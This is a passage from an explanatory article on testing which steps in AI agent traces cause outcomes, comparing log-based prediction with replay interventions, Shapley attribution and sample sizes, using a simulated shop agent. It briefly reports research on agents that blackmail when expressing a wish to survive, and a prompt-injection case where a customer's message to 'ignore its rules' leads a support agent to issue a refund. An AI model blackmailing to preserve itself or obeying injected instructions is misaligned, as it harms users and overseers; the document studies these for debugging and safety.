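A judge model's verdict also depends on which steps it is given. He et al. ran the same judge with the same instructions, with and without the steps that came after the one it was scoring. When the later steps were included, the judge placed the blame later in 59 of 70 episodes and earlier in one. The average shift was just over half the length of the trace, and two other judge models showed a similar pattern.

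When the judge could see the whole trace, 90% of the steps it picked used or revealed a file that belonged to the correct answer, compared with 41% of all steps. He et al. conclude that the judge measures relevance rather than causal contribution. The experiment shows that the judge's choice depends on events after the step, which the step itself may have caused, but it doesn't establish which verdict was right in any episode.

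### When should the two agree?

He and colleagues prove a version of Carlson and Shephard's result for agents. Prediction and intervention give the same answer if the analyst has the complete prefix, the sampling noise is independent, and the environment responds in the same way when someone replays an action. The guarantee fails if the agent shortens its context and the log doesn't show what remained, or if the analyst leaves out a common cause, like the hidden assessment that produced an F of 66. A judge that sees the whole trace has too much information, because it uses the later steps and the outcome as well as the prefix.

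Four-in-a-row was a favourable case because the prompt contained the entire board. Chen and colleagues could use a formula to calculate how good each position looked, then check what the reasoning trace added. No similar formula captures everything relevant when an agent handles e-mail or orders stock.

A step can also have an effect that prediction can't detect because the step never varies. Suppose the shop's agent begins every trace with "I must not order more than the shelves can hold", and deleting this sentence would raise its orders by 30 units. The sentence appears every morning, so it can't help to explain why one order is larger than another. A Granger test would find no effect, although the sentence affects every order. The reverse can happen with sentences that appear in only some traces. Removing sentences that state a wish to survive had little effect on blackmail, although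 a reader might expect such a wish to lead to it.

Even with complete records, the two measures can disagree because they estimate different effects. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time after its original action. Of four alternatives, three also lead to success 60% of the time, and the fourth never does. Zhang's formula subtracts the alternatives' average success rate, 45%, from 60%, which gives the action an effect of 15 percentage points. A judge would be correct to rate the action unimportant if the comparison is with one of the first three alternatives, and essential if it is with the fourth. An analyst should treat a mismatch as an error only if both measures use the same replacement for the step, the same outcome and the same prefix.

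## How can a test be designed to tell the two apart?

A fair comparison must estimate the same effect both ways in one study. The shop can run the study in simulation, where repeating a turn doesn't send real orders to suppliers. First, the agent works through several hundred turns with random alerts, and an analyst fits GMA to the log. Then an experimenter returns to some of those turns, changes the forecast and lets the agent continue.

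In such a study, researchers set both the alert and the forecast. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, designs that manipulate the treatment and mediator together provide stronger evidence about mechanisms if researchers can manipulate the mediator directly. They can do this with a software agent because the forecast is text.

### Choices to make in advance

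The analyst should fix four things before the first run:

- Treatment (Z): a coin toss switches the alert on or off at the start of each turn.
- Mediator (M): the number that the agent writes in a forecast field. A number avoids the errors that come with scoring free text.
- Outcome (R): the number of units that the agent orders.
- Horizon: the number of turns between the forecast and the order. The main comparison uses the order in the same turn, because GMA's A, B and C describe effects within a turn.

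Without these commitments, an analyst could try many combinations of mediator and horizon and report whichever one gave a significant result. Five possible mediators and four horizons make 20 tests, and on average one of them will be significant at the 5% level even if none of the mediators has any effect.

A second comparison could use the next turn's order. GMA can't represent effects on later turns, so the predictive estimate would have to come from a regression that controls only for what the log recorded before today's forecast.

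### Logging and replaying

For every turn, the program saves the full prefix of the forecast, the model version, the sampling settings, the agent's memory, the stock and the state of the simulated customers. A transcript is not enough. *DoVer* could not use published logs of failed runs because they contained only the agents' messages. The researchers had to collect new runs with saved checkpoints, and adding checkpoints to two agent frameworks took considerable engineering.

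The analyst then fits GMA and reports the indirect effect over a range of δ, because δ can't be determined from a single log. The analyst should do this before anyone sees the replay results, to avoid picking the δ that matches them.

The experimenter randomly selects turns to replay, half with an alert and half without. For each turn, the experimenter restores everything to the moment before the forecast, has the agent write ten new forecasts, and lets each run continue until the agent places its order. The ten forecasts share the same prefix and differ only through random sampling, so the slope of the order against the forecast within each turn estimates B, the effect on the order of one extra unit of forecast.

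Control runs restore the turn and reinsert the original forecast, which shows how much orders vary when the forecast stays the same. *Causal Agent Replay*, which describes an open-source tool for such experiments, recommends reporting how often a replayed action matches the recorded one instead of assuming that replay is exact. A model run locally with a fixed random seed and one request at a time did reproduce its actions exactly.

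Resampling produces only a limited range of forecasts. With an alert, the agent might write forecasts between 130 and 150, but never 100. The experiment then measures the effect of small changes around 140, while the indirect effect involves a drop of 40 units, from 140 to 100. Multiplying B by 40 is correct only if the order responds linearly to the forecast.

To check this, the experimenter can replay the same turn without the alert, copy the resulting forecast, and paste it into the run with the alert. This resembles what social scientists call a crossover design, in which the same person takes part in both stages. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) warns that this works only if the first task doesn't change how people respond to the second, and mentions interviewing them again weeks later as a possible remedy. Restoring an agent's saved state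 removes this problem. However, the agent may reject a forecast of 100 because it looks odd beside an alert. If the pasted forecast has a smaller effect than B predicts, the cause could be a nonlinear response or resistance to unnatural text.

The experimenter also has to check that each change took effect. In DoVer's tests on three sets of tasks, between 29% and 67% of interventions were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. In one case, an agent told to jump to the bottom of a web page had no tool for doing so and scrolled down only once. In the shop, the agent might write a second forecast that overrides the changed one. An unchanged order would then be weak evidence about whether orders normally follow forecasts.

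### Comparing the estimates

The comparison is simplest for B, which both methods estimate. Suppose GMA with δ set to 0 gives 0.8, and the replays give 0.3. If GMA's equations fit the agent, the difference of 0.5 is k, the confounding bias, and the analyst can use it to calculate δ. The analyst can estimate A from the coin toss, and multiplying A by the replay estimate of B gives an indirect effect that does not depend on an assumed δ.

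The analyst needs a confidence interval for the difference between the estimates. Zhang points out that two measures don't necessarily differ just because one result is significant and the other is not. With few replays, estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 could easily differ only by chance.

### When redrawing one step redraws the rest

The shop's study tests one step chosen in advance. Searching a whole trace for the step that caused a failure is harder. Causal Agent Replay treats a run as a chain of decisions, each followed by a tool result. An experimenter can intervene in five ways: resample a decision from the same model, force a particular decision, replace a tool result, edit the earlier context, or switch to a different model from a chosen point on.

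After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again, so an irrelevant early step can seem important, as the coin toss did in Mahale's simulation. To address this, the tool looks for the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome, with a confidence interval for the effect that excludes zero. The paper calls this step the point of commitment.

In its main example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The tool identifies the decision rather than the step that issued the refund. Once the agent has decided, redrawing the later steps no longer prevents the refund.

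The rule's result can depend on the number of runs. Suppose the shop's agent is equally likely to judge demand rising or flat, and is then equally likely to choose either of two wordings for its forecast. When it judges demand rising, it over-orders every time after the first wording and 80% of the time after the second. When it judges demand flat, it never over-orders.

In a run with rising demand, the first wording and an over-order, redrawing the judgement lowers the rate of over-ordering from 100% to 45%, while redrawing only the wording lowers it to 90%. With 20 continuations, the interval for the wording's effect will usually include zero, so the rule picks the judgement. With 200, it will pick the wording, although the judgement has a far larger effect. An experimenter should therefore report the effect of every step, not just the one the rule picks.

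### Steps that act together

Redrawing one step at a time also miscounts when two steps jointly cause a failure. Suppose the agent over-orders only if it both exaggerates demand and overlooks leftover stock, and each mistake occurs in 30% of redraws of that step. In the original run, the agent made both. The table shows how likely over-ordering is when the experimenter keeps some of the original steps and redraws the others.

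| Original steps kept | Probability of over-ordering |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Exaggerated demand only | 30% |
| Overlooked stock only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

The two mistakes together add 91 percentage points. When the experimenter redraws the demand step, which comes first, the agent also redraws the stock step, and the effect is 91 points. Redrawing the stock step alone has an effect of 70 points. These two effects add up to 161 points, far more than the 91-point total.

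Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total fairly. The experimenter starts with both steps redrawn and puts the original steps back one at a time, in every order. If the exaggerated demand goes back first, it adds 30 − 9 = 21 points. If it goes back second, it adds 100 − 30 = 70. Its Shapley value is the average, 45.5 points, and the overlooked stock has the same value.

Causal Agent Replay includes a test on a simulated agent with this structure and the same total of 0.91. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. In another simulation, where the middle of three steps was decisive, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified that step.

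Real traces are harder to test than these simulations. Keeping a late step while redrawing an early one can put a forecast of 140 after a new sentence that describes demand as weak. The agent might never write such a combination, so some of the runs used to compute a Shapley value are off-policy edits. Ten steps can be kept or redrawn in 1,024 combinations, so the tool samples random orders instead of trying them all. The tool doesn't support real tools with side effects, such as one that sends an order to a supplier.

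### Repairing a step

Developers often want to rescue a failed run, which calls for a different intervention. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a corrected version and reruns everything after it. A language model proposes three corrections for each step. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Across four benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%.

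A score of 1 shows that a correction at that step could have made the run succeed, but not that the original step caused the failure. Suppose the later steps vary at random, and a rerun succeeds 20% of the time whatever the step contains. At least one of three attempts would then succeed in 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49), giving a harmless step a score of 1. Rerunning the original step three times would reveal this, because the unchanged step would score 1 equally often.

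A correction can also add information the agent never had. The repair prompts included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the score by 21 percentage points on a difficult question-answering benchmark but made almost no difference on school mathematics.

Some of the results also depend on predicted outcomes. The researchers could execute the repaired code for programming problems, but for two web-search benchmarks, a language model judged whether the repaired run would succeed. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each benchmark, 91% and 86% of the accepted repairs were valid. That may be accurate enough for repairing agents, but in a causal test the agent should finish the run.

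### Two agents with known answers

Before studying the real agent, the shop should try both methods on two agents whose structure it knows. In each, a language model writes the forecast and an ordinary program calculates the order. The prefix contains a demand estimate, U, which the analyst leaves out of the GMA model. Both agents write forecasts according to the same rule, 100 + 40Z + U + V, where V is random variation from the sampler. The orders also include random noise, W:

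- The following agent orders its written forecast + 10 + W.
- The ignoring agent orders 110 + 40Z + U + W, whatever it has written.

If U, V and W are independent and have the same variance, the two methods should give these results in long logs:

| Method | Following agent | Ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| GMA with δ = 0 | Indirect 40, direct 0 | Indirect 20, direct 20 |
| GMA with δ = 0.5 | Indirect 24, direct 16 | Indirect 0, direct 40 |
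| Replay with the forecast 40 units lower | Order falls by 40 | Order doesn't change |

The true δ is 0 for the following agent and 0.5 for the ignoring agent. GMA gives the correct result for each agent at its true δ, but no single δ gives the correct result for both. An analyst who assumed no confounding would conclude that half of the alert's effect on the ignoring agent passes through the forecast, when the forecast actually has no influence.

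Replay gives the right answer for both agents without requiring a value for δ. Comparing it with GMA also recovers the confounding. For the ignoring agent, GMA with δ = 0 estimates B as 0.5 and replay estimates it as 0, so k is 0.5, which corresponds to δ = 0.5 here.

If replay changes what the agent that ignores the forecast orders, the experimenter has probably restored the state incorrectly or changed something besides the forecast. If GMA gives the wrong answer at the true δ, the likely causes are errors in extracting the forecast or an incorrect model.

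Agents that learn their behaviour would be a harder test than agents with a fixed program. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* suggests a way to build them. It studies small transformers trained on arithmetic with controlled amounts of noise in the reasoning steps. With little noise, the models use their written steps, but above a certain noise level, changing the steps barely affects the answer.

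A test that works on known agents may not work on others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests with known answers are tied to particular tasks and constructions. For example, the shop's real agent might reject a replaced forecast, which neither programmed agent can do.

### How many runs?

Suppose the outcome is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the order exceeds 130 units, and the experimenter compares runs with high forecasts to runs with low ones. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates of "yes" in the two arms. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

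n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

*Statistical primer*, a medical guide to sample sizes, lists the values 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of the stated size if it exists.

| Rates compared | Difference | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | about 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | about 1,560 |

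Other approximations give slightly different sample sizes. For rates of 50% and 60%, *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, gives 389 per group.

A null result from the smaller study, with 385 runs per arm, would not rule out modest effects. If both arms come out at 50%, the 95% interval for the difference is about −7 to +7 percentage points. With 1,560 runs per arm, it is about −3.5 to +3.5 points.

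Comparing the order quantities themselves usually takes fewer runs than comparing yes-or-no answers, because reducing a quantity to yes or no discards information. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 runs per arm, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

All these figures assume independent runs, but continuations from the same turn share a prefix. Clustered standard errors account for similarity within groups, such as runs from one turn. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, lists them among the tools needed to analyse evaluations properly.

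The number of turns can matter more than the number of continuations. Suppose the forecast's effect varies between turns with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 39 turns, even unlimited continuations would leave a standard error of 30/√39 = 4.8 points, so the study would have 80% power only for average effects of at least 13.5 points. To detect an average effect of 10 points with the same power, it would need at least 71 turns.

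### What log analysis is still useful for

Replaying every step of a trace is rarely practical. With two arms of 385 runs per step, testing all the steps in a 200-step trace would take 154,000 runs, while testing five would take 3,850. An experimenter can use predictive estimates to help choose which five to test.

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a model to predict which events in a log would have large effects on replay. The model uses 13 features, such as an event's position in the flow of messages and whether later steps retrieve it from memory. On types of trace absent from its training data, its five picks per trace included 93% of the high-effect events, compared with 45% for random picks. Picking the last five events captured only 29%, and more novel or uncertain events tended to have smaller effects.

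Like Granger tests, these features come from finished logs. But the model needed replay results for training, and those replays were deterministic and removed events instead of replacing them with plausible alternatives. An experimenter who uses such a screen should also test some randomly chosen steps, because logs can't show the effect of a sentence that appears in every trace.

Some logs can't be replayed, because the provider has withdrawn the model or the outcome depended on real customers. An analyst can still use GMA to report how the indirect effect changes with δ. Replays of a similar agent could narrow the range of δ, if there is good reason to think that confounding is about equally strong in both agents. Log estimates are also easy to update, and a sudden change in them after a new model version is a reason to repeat the replays.

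### Reading the results together

In the table below, an effect in the log means that GMA with δ = 0 estimates a B clearly different from zero. "No effect" means that the interval is narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter, so a nonsignificant result from a small study is not enough by itself. The conclusions apply to the model version, task and range of forecasts studied.

| Log analysis | Replay | What the combination supports |
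|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The written forecast is a cause of the order. If the two estimates are also similar in size, confounding in this log is probably weak. |
| Effect | No effect | The forecast predicts the order because they share a cause, such as a decision the agent made earlier. It may help a monitor, but correcting it won't change the order. |
| No effect | Effect | The forecast is a cause that the log conceals, for example because confounding cancels its effect. |
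| No effect | No effect | The order doesn't depend on the written forecast. The alert may still affect the order by another route. |
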